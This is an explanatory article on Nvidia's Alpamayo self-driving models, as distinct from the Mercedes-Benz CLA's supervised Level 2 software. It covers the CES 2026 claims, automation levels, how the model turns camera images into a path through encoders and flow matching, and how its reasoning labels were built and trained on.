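# Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models and the Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia DRIVE

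## What was announced in January 2026?

Alpamayo is a family of AI models, software tools and driving data that the American chip company Nvidia publishes for developers of self-driving cars. The models take video from a car's cameras and produce a path for the car to follow, along with a short written reason for it. Nvidia (2026) introduced the family on 5 January 2026 at CES, the yearly electronics trade show in Las Vegas. In the same keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car for ordinary buyers, with DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software for production cars.

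Alpamayo and the software in the CLA are different products. Alpamayo is material for developers, intended for driverless cars, while the CLA's software assists a driver who must watch the road at all times. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of some of what Huang said on stage.

### The Alpamayo release

Alpamayo 1, the model Nvidia released at CES, is a neural network with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and produces text and actions. In driving, the action is a trajectory, the car's planned path as a series of positions and headings. Alpamayo 1 generates 64 of these points, a tenth of a second apart, to cover the next 6.4 seconds. The text is a reasoning trace, a brief statement of what the car will do and why, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb.

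Nvidia posted the trained parameters, or weights, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with scripts for running the model. It also offered AlpaSim, an open-source simulator for testing driving models in artificial traffic, and the Physical AI Open Datasets, with more than 1,700 hours of recorded driving. Huang said that Nvidia also opens "the data that we use to train those models". That was true of at most a small part of Alpamayo's training data. Nvidia (2026) said on a fact page from August that Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of driving, and described that collection as private.

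Much of the package was already public. Nvidia had released AlpaSim, some of the data and a model called Alpamayo-R1 at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2025. Its researchers had described the model in a paper the month before. According to Nvidia, Alpamayo 1 is the same model under a new name.

Nvidia wrote in the press release that the models serve as teachers rather than "running directly in-vehicle", so it was not offering Alpamayo 1 as the software for a customer's car. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, called the teacher. A developer runs Alpamayo in a data centre over many hours of recorded driving, keeps the paths and reasons it produces, and trains a compact network to reproduce them. The compact network then goes into the car. Nvidia also suggested using Alpamayo 1 to label recordings automatically and to grade other driving software.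 SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduced open-source AI models for humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles* (2026), a news report from the same day, correctly reported that the model was not meant to run in vehicles.

The press release describes the model's intended use, not a physical limit. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the research paper behind the model, reports successful tests in a vehicle on city roads.

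### Huang's claims on stage

Huang called Alpamayo "the world's first thinking, reasoning autonomous vehicle AI", according to Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, a transcript of the keynote. That claim is too strong, because the research paper lists earlier driving models that produce written reasoning, including Poutine, which won a 2025 driving-model competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo. The narrower claim in the press release is that Nvidia was the first to release an *open* reasoning VLA for difficult driving situations.

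The most widely quoted line came from Huang's written statement, "The ChatGPT moment for physical AI is here". Physical AI is Nvidia's term for AI that controls machines in the real world. A narrator in one of the keynote's own videos said the moment was "nearly here". Huang named robotaxis among the first to benefit, but Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia did not plan to begin testing a robotaxi service with a partner until 2027. The press release also named the carmakers Lucid and JLR, the ride-hailing company Uber and the research group Berkeley DeepDrive, but only as "showing interest" in Alpamayo.

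Huang then played a video, just under three minutes long, of the CLA driving through San Francisco. He said the drive was "one shot" and "no hands". It shows that the system could handle that route on that day, but not how often a driver would have to step in, because it was a single trip that the maker selected.

### The Mercedes-Benz CLA and its dates

Huang called the CLA Nvidia's "first entire stack endeavor". A stack is the full set of layers a system needs, here from the chips in the car to the driving software. Huang said Mercedes-Benz had agreed to the partnership five years earlier and that Nvidia's self-driving team had grown to several thousand people.

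Huang promised the car for US roads in the first quarter of 2026 and for Europe in the second, and thought Asia would follow in the third and fourth. Nvidia was more cautious in a blog post on the CLA for the same show, which said it expected the driving software on US roads "by end of this year". The two dates may refer to slightly different things. Huang spoke of the car being on the road, while the blog post was about "point-to-point" assistance, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates from one address to another under the driver's supervision. Still, someone who heard only the keynote would have expected that feature by the end of March.

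Huang was also imprecise about what runs in the car. On stage, he described Alpamayo as the model layer of the stack and the Mercedes as the application on top of it. He said that Nvidia would keep updating the car with new versions of Alpamayo, and described a safety check that hands control either to Alpamayo or to a simpler conventional system. Nvidia's written summary of the keynote likewise presented the CLA as the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo". However, the blog post on the CLA names only DRIVE AV, not Alpamayo. Huang may have been using "Alpamayo" for Nvidia's driving networks in general. Taken literally, though, the keynote conflicts with the press release of the same day, which is more carefully worded.

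### Levels of automation

The two products are also intended for different levels of automation. The level names in this table come from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that carmakers and regulators use. The descriptions follow *Levels of Automation*, a summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives |
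|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human. The system may warn or brake in an emergency. |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human. The system either steers or controls speed. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, who must supervise at all times. The system steers and controls speed. |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system. The human must take over on request. |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within a limited service area. It needs no human driver. |
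| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, on all roads and in all conditions. |

An SAE level describes how human and machine divide responsibility for driving. It applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, though a negligent one. Likewise, a Level 2 system remains Level 2 even if it drives for an hour without a mistake.

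This is awkward for companies that want to advertise their Level 2 systems as better than their competitors'. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, says its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, coined the term "L2+" for features such as hands-free motorway driving. Mercedes-Benz called MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, its address-to-address system for the CLA, "Level 2++". Nvidia uses the same label on its page about the partnership and wrote "enhanced level 2" in the CES blog post.

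SAE's standard has no plus grades. The Autopian's *PSA*, an article on a car enthusiasts' site, attacked the label as marketing that misleads drivers, and compared it to leaving a six-year-old alone for the weekend because the child is clever. The objection is correct by definition. The pluses do reflect a real difference in capability, since a system that copes with city junctions can do more than one that keeps its lane on a motorway, but the driver must still watch the road. NHTSA tells American buyers that no car on sale is fully automated or self-driving.

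Nvidia, by contrast, presented Alpamayo as a route to Level 4. That is much harder to achieve than Level 2, because the system has to handle situations its developers never thought of without a human there to catch its mistakes.

### End-to-end driving and the long tail

Conventional self-driving software divides the work into modules. A perception module finds the lanes, vehicles, people and traffic signals around the car. A prediction module estimates where the vehicles and people will move, and a planning module chooses a path. Engineers decide what each module passes to the next, for example a list of objects with their positions and speeds. This lets them inspect every stage, but information that doesn't fit the chosen format, such as a police officer's hand signal, never reaches the planning module.

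End-to-end software replaces the chain with a neural network that turns camera images into the car's motion, so training can adjust all of it together. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a broad industry shift towards this approach. Developers usually train such networks by imitation. They record human drivers, have the network predict a path for each recorded moment, and adjust its parameters to reduce the average distance between the predicted path and the human's.

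Training to minimise that average does very little to correct errors in rare situations. Suppose that one recording in 100,000 shows a busy junction where the traffic light has lost power. If the network is ten metres off in every such recording, its average error rises by only a tenth of a millimetre. Cutting the error in ordinary driving by one centimetre would improve the average a hundred times as much as eliminating the error at those junctions.

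More recordings would help, but they would not fully solve the problem. Most American states require drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, where cars take turns. In practice, one driver creeps forward, another waits for a large gap and a third follows the car in front. The recordings show what drivers did but not why. They show that a driver stood still for four seconds, for example, but not that the driver was letting the car on the right go first. The network has also learned from many ordinary junctions that cars wait for green, and from many junctions without signals that traffic on the main road keeps going. At a dead traffic light, it may therefore wait for a green light that never comes, or drive straight through.

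Dead traffic lights, lane closures that the map does not show, and vans double-parked in a cycle lane are all examples of what engineers call the long tail. Each such situation is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. *Alpamayo-R1* describes end-to-end networks as brittle in these situations because training examples are sparse and the networks have a limited ability to model cause and effect.

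Nvidia's answer is to have the model reason in words before it chooses a path. Ali Kani, Nvidia's head of automotive, gave the example of a traffic light outage in a press briefing, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin architecture to power AI agents*. He said a reasoning model can break the problem into steps and go through the possibilities to find the safest path. Huang argued in the keynote that nobody can collect every scenario in every country, but that a rare scenario very likely consists of smaller, quite normal ones, and the car "just needs to reason about it." In Kani's example, the smaller scenarios would be a signal that isn't working, cars arriving from several sides, and an all-way stop.

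The idea is plausible, but Huang gave no figures for it on stage. It also skips the difficult step of picking the right familiar pieces. A model that mistakes the dead light for a junction without signals can reason sensibly from that mistake and still cause a collision.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Experiments can test whether the reasoning helps, but the results depend heavily on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, the model predicts a path from a recorded drive, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human drove. The prediction does not change what happens next in the recording. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can penalise good driving. A model that crosses a junction one second before the human did scores worse, even if both crossings were safe.

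In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next image shows the kerb closer, and the model has to recover from a position that careful human drivers seldom get into. Small errors can add up to a crash, and an open-loop score may not reveal this risk. Road tests are always closed-loop, and tests in a simulator such as AlpaSim can be too if the simulator generates new images as the car moves. Training can also be open-loop or closed-loop. Nvidia acknowledges in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* that most recipes for training driving models are open-loop, although a car's actions on the road always affect what happens next.

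### The Alpamayo models to December 2026

Nvidia has added to the Alpamayo family several times since CES, most recently with a model for use inside the car. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (Nvidia, 2026) describes that model. Nvidia now calls the two oldest releases Alpamayo 1 Nano and Alpamayo 1.5 Nano.

- November 2025: the *Alpamayo-R1* paper
- 5 January 2026: Alpamayo 1
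- Spring 2026: Alpamayo 1.5
- Around 1 June 2026: Alpamayo 2 Super (announcement)
- 4 August 2026: Alpamayo 2 Super (commercial release)
- 10 November 2026: Alpamayo 2 Edge

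## How does Alpamayo turn camera images into a driving path?

Alpamayo-R1, the research model that Nvidia later released as Alpamayo 1, turns camera images into a path in three steps. An image encoder converts the images into a form a language model can process. A vision-language model, which Nvidia calls the backbone, combines the encoder's output with the car's recent motion and generates the reasoning trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the accelerations and steering that make up the path.

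Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) round a gentle left-hand bend when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The car needs to slow down while still following the bend.

### From images to tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of the same kind, so the model can process pictures and words in one sequence.

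Alpamayo-R1's standard encoder divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image 448 pixels wide and 280 pixels high has 32 columns and 20 rows of these squares. The encoder then halves the resolution in both directions, which leaves 16 × 10 = 160 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A pedestrian close to the car fills many tokens, but a distant one may fill only part of a single token. A telephoto camera helps with this, and the model uses one with a 30-degree field of view alongside a 120-degree wide-angle camera.

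The number of tokens grows quickly with the number of cameras. Self-driving cars often have six to ten cameras, and the model needs several frames from each to estimate how things are moving. With seven cameras and four frames from each, the encoder would produce 4,480 tokens, compared with about 40 for a typical reasoning trace.

Every token has to pass through every layer of the backbone, so extra tokens make the model slower. In *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving*, Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia found that the backbone took up most of the running time, and that the total rose in proportion to the number of cameras. With a standard image encoder, the error in the predicted path was 18% higher with seven cameras than with four, even though seven cameras provided more information. Training with seven cameras was also unstable, and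 the researchers suggested that the long token sequences might be the reason.

### Fewer tokens from more cameras

Many of these tokens are redundant because the views of neighbouring cameras overlap and successive frames look almost the same. Nvidia's researchers developed two encoders that take advantage of this, and Alpamayo-R1 can use either.

The triplane encoder, from Ivanovic and colleagues, replaces the separate pictures with one representation of the space around the car, made up of three flat grids that show the scene from above, from the side and from the front. The grids extend 180 metres ahead, behind, left and right, with smaller cells near the car and larger ones further away. To fill them, the encoder uses the position and angle of each camera to calculate where a point in space would appear in the pictures, and collects the image information from there. The researchers trained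 the encoder to reconstruct the original pictures from the grids, which requires no human labels.

The top-down grid has 96 by 96 cells, and the other two have 96 by 48 each. Cutting them into blocks of 8 by 8 cells gives 144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens for each moment in time, however many cameras the car has. With seven cameras, that is about 41 tokens per image instead of 160.

The other encoder, Flex, has no built-in geometry. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a fixed number of "scene tokens" to the image tokens from all cameras and frames. A small eight-layer network lets all these tokens exchange information. Flex then discards the image tokens and passes only the scene tokens to the backbone. Because the backbone receives no other information about the scene, training leads the scene tokens to hold what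 helps predict the path.

In a test with two cameras and nine frames from each, Flex replaced 2,880 image tokens with 900 scene tokens. The driving model processed 2.2 times as many clips per second, and its path error fell from 0.80 to 0.76 metres.

Nvidia's researchers also compared the encoders for *Alpamayo-R1*, using four cameras. Triplanes with 104 tokens per image gave a 3% lower path error than the standard encoder, but with 45 tokens the error was 4% higher. Flex cut the error by 2% with eight tokens per image, a twentieth of the standard number.

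An encoder that compresses images this strongly might lose a vital detail, such as a cyclist approaching from behind. These tests could easily miss such a loss, because rare situations barely affect an average error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test drives do not emphasise rare cases that require side or rear cameras.

By default, Alpamayo-R1 uses the standard encoder with 160 tokens per image. Most experiments in the paper use only two front cameras, which leaves less redundancy to remove. Nvidia's researchers expect triplanes to work best with many cameras and a short history, and Flex with many cameras and a long one.

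### The reasoning trace

Alpamayo's backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia trained for physical AI. It receives the image tokens and the car's recent motion as one sequence, with optional text such as a route instruction. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the released model has a standing instruction to output its reasoning before the trajectory.

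The backbone generates the trace one token at a time, and each new token depends on the images, the motion and the words so far. For the car on the bend, the trace might be "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian stepping into the road."

The action expert receives this sentence through the backbone's key-value cache rather than as plain text. Like other language models, the backbone is a transformer, a network in which tokens draw information from earlier tokens. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The key determines how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value is the information that they take from it. The backbone stores the keys and values in the cache to avoid computing them again for each new word. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert draws on the cache of the matching backbone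 layer.

The cache covers the images and past motion as well as the trace. The action expert could therefore brake for the pedestrian even if the pedestrian was not in the trace, or fail to brake even if the trace included "slow down". The trace can influence the path, but the design does not guarantee that the two agree. Nvidia tried to improve the agreement with a reward in a later stage of training.

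Other vision-language models could in principle serve as the backbone. Nvidia's researchers chose Cosmos-Reason partly because of its score on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 66.2, compared with 62.2 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model of the same size. The researchers also found larger backbones predict better paths. In a test with general-purpose models, the path error was 11% lower with 7 billion parameters than with half a billion. However, the smallest model also had a different image encoder, so size may not explain the whole difference.

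### Acceleration and curvature

For each tenth of a second of the path, the action expert generates an acceleration and a curvature instead of generating positions and headings directly. Curvature measures how sharply the path bends. For example, a curvature of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 50 metres (1 ÷ 0.02). The full path has 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, or 128 numbers.

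Nvidia's researchers first trained the model to predict positions, but noise in the sensor data often made training less successful. Small errors in position produce large errors in acceleration. If each recorded position is wrong by up to 5 centimetres, the acceleration calculated from three successive positions can be wrong by up to 20 m/s², about twice a car's hardest braking. The researchers therefore calculated smoother accelerations and curvatures that closely reproduce each recorded drive, and trained the model on those.

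To turn the action expert's output back into positions, the software uses a unicycle model. This is a simple description of a vehicle that always moves in the direction it is pointing. The equations for one step are:

```
speed      v′ = v + a·Δt
heading    θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²
forward    x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)
sideways   y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)
```

Here *a* is the acceleration, *κ* the curvature and *Δt* the step of 0.1 seconds. A dash marks the value at the end of the step.

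The car on the bend starts at 10 m/s, and its position and heading are zero. Suppose the action expert generates an acceleration of −2 m/s², which is moderate braking, and a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The first step gives:

```
v′ = 10 − 2 × 0.1                                =  9.8 m/s
θ′ = 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.02 × 2 × 0.1²       =  0.0198 rad
x′ = ½ × 0.1 × (10 + 9.8 × cos 0.0198)           ≈  0.99 m
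y′ = ½ × 0.1 × (0 + 9.8 × sin 0.0198)            ≈  0.01 m
```

The car has moved 99 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre to the left, and has turned by just over one degree. The software repeats the calculation for the remaining 63 pairs, starting each one from the previous result. If the braking stayed the same, the car would stop after five seconds, 25 metres further along the bend.

The unicycle model rules out paths on which the car jumps sideways, but it has no limit on tyre grip. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a fact page about Alpamayo, is therefore only partly right that this representation makes the paths physically feasible. The sideways acceleration in a bend is the curvature times the square of the speed, which is a comfortable 2 m/s² in the example. At 30 m/s, the same curvature would require 18 m/s². An ordinary car would skid well before that, but the model would still allow the path.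 The network has to learn such limits from its training data, or other software has to enforce them.

Errors also build up over the path. If the acceleration is wrong by 0.1 m/s² throughout, the car's final position is off by about two metres after 6.4 seconds.

### Flow matching

There is often more than one good path. A car behind a double-parked van can wait or steer around it. A network trained to output a single path with the smallest average error could produce a compromise between the two that clips the corner of the van. Alpamayo-R1 avoids this with flow matching, which generates one complete option at a time.

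The action expert starts with 128 random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a plan. At each step, it predicts how the numbers should change, given their current values and the cache. Nvidia also describes the action expert as "diffusion-based", because flow matching is closely related to the diffusion methods behind many image generators.

For training, the researchers take the plan from a recorded drive, *A*, and a set of random numbers, *ε*. They mix the two in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

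```
A_t = t·A + (1 − t)·ε
```

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded plan. In between, it moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant rate of *A* − *ε*. The action expert receives only the mixture, the value of *t* and the cached information *c*, and has to predict that rate. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average size of its error:

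```
loss = average of ‖ u(A_t, t, c) − (A − ε) ‖
```

Here *u* is the action expert's prediction. Suppose that for one of the 128 numbers, the recorded acceleration is −2 and the random number is 1. At *t* = 0.4, the mixture is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, and the correct prediction is −2 − 1 = −3.

On a new drive, there is no recorded plan to aim for. The action expert starts from random numbers and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts. This is called an Euler update:

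```
A_(t+δ) = A_t + δ·u(A_t, t, c)
```

The default step size *δ* is 0.1, so it takes ten updates to get from noise to a plan. In the example, if the prediction were −3 every time, each update would subtract 0.3, and the number would go from 1 to −2. In practice, the predictions change between updates. Early on, the numbers are mostly noise and could still become many different plans, but each update leaves fewer possibilities. A different random start can lead to a different plan, so developers can generate several possible paths for the same scene.

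During training, the researchers prevent the action expert's errors from changing the backbone. The backbone instead learns about motion by predicting the 128 numbers as tokens, with each acceleration and curvature rounded to one of a fixed set of values. It therefore learns words and movements in the same format, which makes the later reinforcement learning easier. The finished model skips these motion tokens when it drives, because generating 128 of them one by one would take much longer than flow matching.

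### How flow matching compares with tokens

Nvidia's researchers compared a flow-matching model with one of the same size, trained on the same data, that generates its path token by token. To keep the token-by-token model fast, they compressed the whole path into six tokens. The flow-matching model used five updates instead of the usual ten.

| Measure | Token by token | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
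| Path error (minADE) | 0.681 m | 0.644 m |
| Paths with comfortable acceleration | 44% | 97% |
| Distance between at-fault incidents in simulation | 0.59 ± 0.17 km | 1.27 ± 0.34 km |
| Relative speed of generating the path | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The path error here is the average distance from the human driver's path, counting only the best of six attempts. It fell by 5%, while the share of comfortable paths more than doubled. Comfort can improve without much change in path error because a path can stay within centimetres of the human's and still require abrupt braking and acceleration.

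In a real car, a controller would smooth out some of this jerkiness. But the simulator also has a controller that follows the predicted path, and the flow-matching model still drove about twice as far between incidents, so flow matching probably does more than make the path look smoother.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from flow matching, because the two models also represent the path differently. A code of only six tokens may lose fine detail. A token-based model that generated all 128 numbers might have produced smoother paths, but it would have been far slower.

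### Alpamayo 1, 1.5 and 2 Super

The three large models that Nvidia has released all combine a Cosmos backbone with an action expert and produce a reasoning trace and a path of 64 points. They differ in size and in their other inputs and outputs. The table draws on *LLM Info* and Nvidia's model cards, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) and *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026).

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
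|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason, 8.2 billion parameters | Cosmos-Reason2, 8.2 billion | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, 32 billion |
| Action expert | 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Cameras | Four: front wide, front telephoto, left and right | The same four by default, but the number can vary | Up to seven, covering all directions |
| Text input | Commands | Commands, navigation guidance, questions | Commands, navigation guidance, questions |
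| Additional outputs | None | Answers to questions | Answers, meta-actions, boxes around objects, labels for training data |

In Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia made the backbone almost four times as large as before and kept the action expert the same size. Alpamayo 1.5 runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model used about 70 gigabytes in Nvidia's test with seven cameras.

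Alpamayo 1.5 adds navigation guidance, which indicates where the car is supposed to go. Without it, a model has to infer from the scene whether the driver wants to turn at a junction. Support for different numbers of cameras is less well established because, according to the model card, Nvidia trained 1.5 mainly with the standard four cameras and tested it only with those.

The rear cameras of Alpamayo 2 Super should help with lane changes and merging, when the car needs to know what is coming from behind. Developers do not have to use every camera for every task. Nvidia's example programs use six, leaving out the rear telephoto camera when generating a path and the front telephoto camera when answering questions. For tests in the AlpaSim simulator, Nvidia published a configuration for 2 Super that uses only the four cameras of the earlier models, so a test with it would not show whether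 the rear view improves the driving.

Meta-actions are short descriptions of a manoeuvre, such as "yield", "stop" or "change lanes". Developers who want to keep a conventional planning module can give it the manoeuvre from Alpamayo and have it work out the exact path. The boxes mark the objects named in an answer. If the answer includes a pedestrian, a developer can check whether the box contains one.

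All three models receive only four recent frames from each camera. In Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, these frames cover 0.4 seconds, compared with the two seconds of history described in the research paper. The record of the car's own movement goes back 1.6 seconds in Alpamayo 1.5, but it contains nothing about other road users. The video is long enough to estimate how fast a pedestrian is walking, but it cannot show whose turn it is at an all-way stop if the other cars are all standing still. The order there depends on who arrived first, which may have been several seconds earlier.

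## How was Alpamayo taught to reason about driving?

A recording of a human driver contains images and a path, but not the driver's reasons. To train a model that writes reasons, Nvidia's researchers added them afterwards to 700,000 video segments, mostly with the help of another AI model, and called the result the Chain of Causation dataset. Alpamayo-R1 learned from it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and is trained to favour the ones that score best.

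### Faults in earlier explanations

Other research groups had already published driving videos with written explanations. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes three faults that make many of these explanations poor training material.

Some explanations are vague about how the car should behave. In one example, a person pushes a trolley along the road towards the car, and the explanation ends with "Please be cautious." A cautious driver might brake, steer to one side or just keep watching, so the sentence does little to help a model predict the car's path.

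Others give superficial causes, such as sunny weather or a wide road. These may describe the scene accurately, but they would be just as true if the driver had done something else, so a model can learn to write them without learning anything about driving.

Showing annotators the entire clip causes a less obvious fault. In the earlier example of the car on the bend, the driver brakes when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the pedestrian dropped a phone two seconds later and stopped in the middle of the road to pick it up, an annotator who had seen the whole clip might write that the driver braked because someone was standing in the road, even though nobody was standing there when the driver braked. A model that trains on many such explanations learns to state causes it has no evidence for. Nvidia's researchers call this causal confusion.

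The Chain of Causation format is designed to prevent these faults. Each trace has to name a concrete decision, include only the causes that led to it, and use only what was visible beforehand.

### Finding the moment of decision

Most driving involves no decision worth explaining, so the researchers wrote rules that search the recordings for 16 types of scenario. Eleven are reactive, meaning the driver has to respond at once to something like a red light or a car cutting in. The other five are proactive, meaning the driver has to assess the situation but need not act yet, for example while waiting for a gap to change lanes. The proactive scenarios include pedestrians who want to cross but let the car go first, which gives the model examples where not braking is correct. The researchers also balanced the number of clips from each type so that everyday events would not dominate the data.

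Each clip lasts 20 seconds. The next step is to mark a keyframe, the moment at which the model has to explain and plan. In most reactive scenarios, this is half a second before the driver starts to brake, accelerate or steer. By then the cause is usually visible, but the car's motion does not yet show the driver's response. If the keyframe came after braking began, the model could continue the slowdown from the car's recent motion and ignore its cause, such as a pedestrian.

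Some scenarios need a different rule. When a driver slows down for a traffic light that is still green, the keyframe is the frame in which the light changes, because a trace for an earlier moment could not give the red light as the cause. When another car cuts in, the keyframe is the moment it starts to indicate, or to move over if it doesn't indicate. For proactive scenarios, the researchers mark a period instead of a single moment and take keyframes from it.

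### From causes to a written trace

A human annotator works with the two seconds before the keyframe and the six seconds after it. They first look at the two seconds before and note anything that might influence the driver, such as other road users, traffic lights, signs, lane markings, the shape of the road, the planned route or the weather.

The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and selects at most one speed decision and at most one steering decision from a fixed list.

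| Speed | Steering |
|---|---|
| Keep to a target speed | Keep to the lane |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | Merge or split where roads join or divide |
| Adapt to the road, such as a bend or speed bump | Move over within the lane |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | Move partly out of the lane around an obstacle |
| Accelerate to overtake | Change lanes |
| Yield to another road user | Pull over |
| Stop at a fixed point, such as a red light | Turn |
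| | Abort a manoeuvre |

If the driver made several decisions in those six seconds, only the first one counts. The annotator then combines the decision and its causes in a short text. For the car on the bend, the finished label could look like this:

```
Braking starts:  12.0 s into the clip
Keyframe:        11.5 s
Cause:           pedestrian stepping off the kerb (visible between 9.5 and 11.5 s)
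Speed:           yield
Steering:        none
Trace:           "Slow down to yield to the pedestrian stepping into the road."
```

The trace omits the bend because the car did not brake for it. The steering entry is "none" because the car stays in its lane and annotators record a decision only when something changes. The trace also omits the dropped phone because it fell after the keyframe.

The closed list makes traces easy to compare with paths. "Yield" implies that the car slows down or stops, and software can check whether it does. But a driver's subtler behaviour also has to fit one of the 15 descriptions. The list has no separate entry, for example, for creeping forward at a junction to signal an intention to go.

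Annotators can use the two seconds before the keyframe, but Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 receive only 0.4 seconds of video. If Nvidia trained them on traces from the two-second window, some of those traces contain causes that the models could not see. For instance, if a child disappears behind a parked van one second before the keyframe, the annotator can name the child, but the child is not in any frame the model receives. This would be a mild form of the fault that the keyframe is meant to prevent.

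### Labels from people and from GPT-5

Writing such labels by hand is slow. Nvidia's researchers estimated that people needed to verify about 10% of the data, and used AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the rest.

The human annotators used a tool that separates the video before the keyframe from the video after it. The tool also shows the car's speed, acceleration and steering, and an overhead map of the scene. Annotators discarded clips in which the driver did something illegal or unsafe, so that the model would not learn to imitate it. A second annotator checked every label, and experienced auditors checked 10% to 20% of them again. One rule was to prefer the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the trace should give the stopped car as the reason rather than the light.

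For the automatic labels, software first finds the keyframes. It describes the car's motion ten times a second with simple meta-actions, such as "gentle decelerate", "steer left" or "maintain speed". A change of meta-action marks a possible decision. GPT-5 then receives two video frames per second, along with the car's path, motion data and meta-actions. The prompt instructs it to look for causes in the two seconds before the keyframe and to use the six seconds after it only to determine the decision. GPT-5 ranks the causes by importance, keeps those that directly influenced the driver and writes the trace. The protection against causal confusion is probably weaker here than in the human process, because it depends on GPT-5 following the prompt.

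To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-5 grade those on 2,000 selected samples. Language models can make mistakes when judging long chains of cause and effect, so GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about the decision, the presence of causes and the link between the two instead of giving an overall grade. People who graded the same automatic labels agreed with GPT-5 in 92% of cases.

The 92% figure means that GPT-5 was a fairly reliable grader, not that 92% of the traces were correct. GPT-5 was grading the kind of labels it had written itself, and a model that overlooks a cyclist when writing a trace may overlook the same cyclist when grading it. The human comparison suggests that this did not happen often.

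With this method, structured traces scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones, or 2.3 times as high. The maximum score is 100%, so the free-form traces scored at most 43%. How good the structured traces were is not clear from the relative increase. The comparison also favours them because the questions are about explicit decisions and causes, which only the structured format requires.

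Nvidia's researchers argue that automatic labels don't need to be perfect, because people also disagree about causes in complicated traffic and a large number of imperfect labels can still improve a model. This is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many examples, but less convincing for systematic ones. If GPT-5 regularly attributed braking to the car ahead when the real reason was a pedestrian further on, more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

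The full dataset has 700,000 labelled video segments. Even if each were a complete 20-second clip, they would total less than 4,000 hours, about 5% of the 80,000 hours of driving in Nvidia's private collection. Alpamayo-R1 therefore learned most of its driving from recordings without written reasons.

### Adding actions

The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, could answer questions about images before it became part of a driving model. Nvidia had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, including 24,700 about driving videos. For Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia added another 100,000 driving examples, labeled with important objects and the reasoning behind the next action. After this training, the model could describe a street but could not produce a path for the car to follow.

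In the first stage of training, the backbone learned to predict the 128 motion tokens of each recorded path, and the action expert learned to generate paths by flow matching.

The backbone's loss in this stage is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Reducing the average loss requires raising the probabilities of what the human driver did.

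### Supervised fine-tuning

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the Chain of Causation dataset. Each example contains the images and recent motion, a trace, and the path that the human drove. The loss is:

```
loss = average of −log π(trace, path | images, motion)
```

Here *π* is the probability that the model gives to the correct trace and path together. It is the product of the individual token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropy losses. The trace comes before the path in the sequence, so when the model learns to predict the tokens for braking, it has already received the sentence about the pedestrian and can learn to connect the two.

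Nvidia's researchers give four reasons why this stage is not enough:

- The model also imitates the errors in the automatic labels.
- It may memorise common explanations and fail to apply them to new situations.
- It may name causes that are not in the images, because nothing in the loss specifically penalises this.
- The trace and the path may contradict each other.

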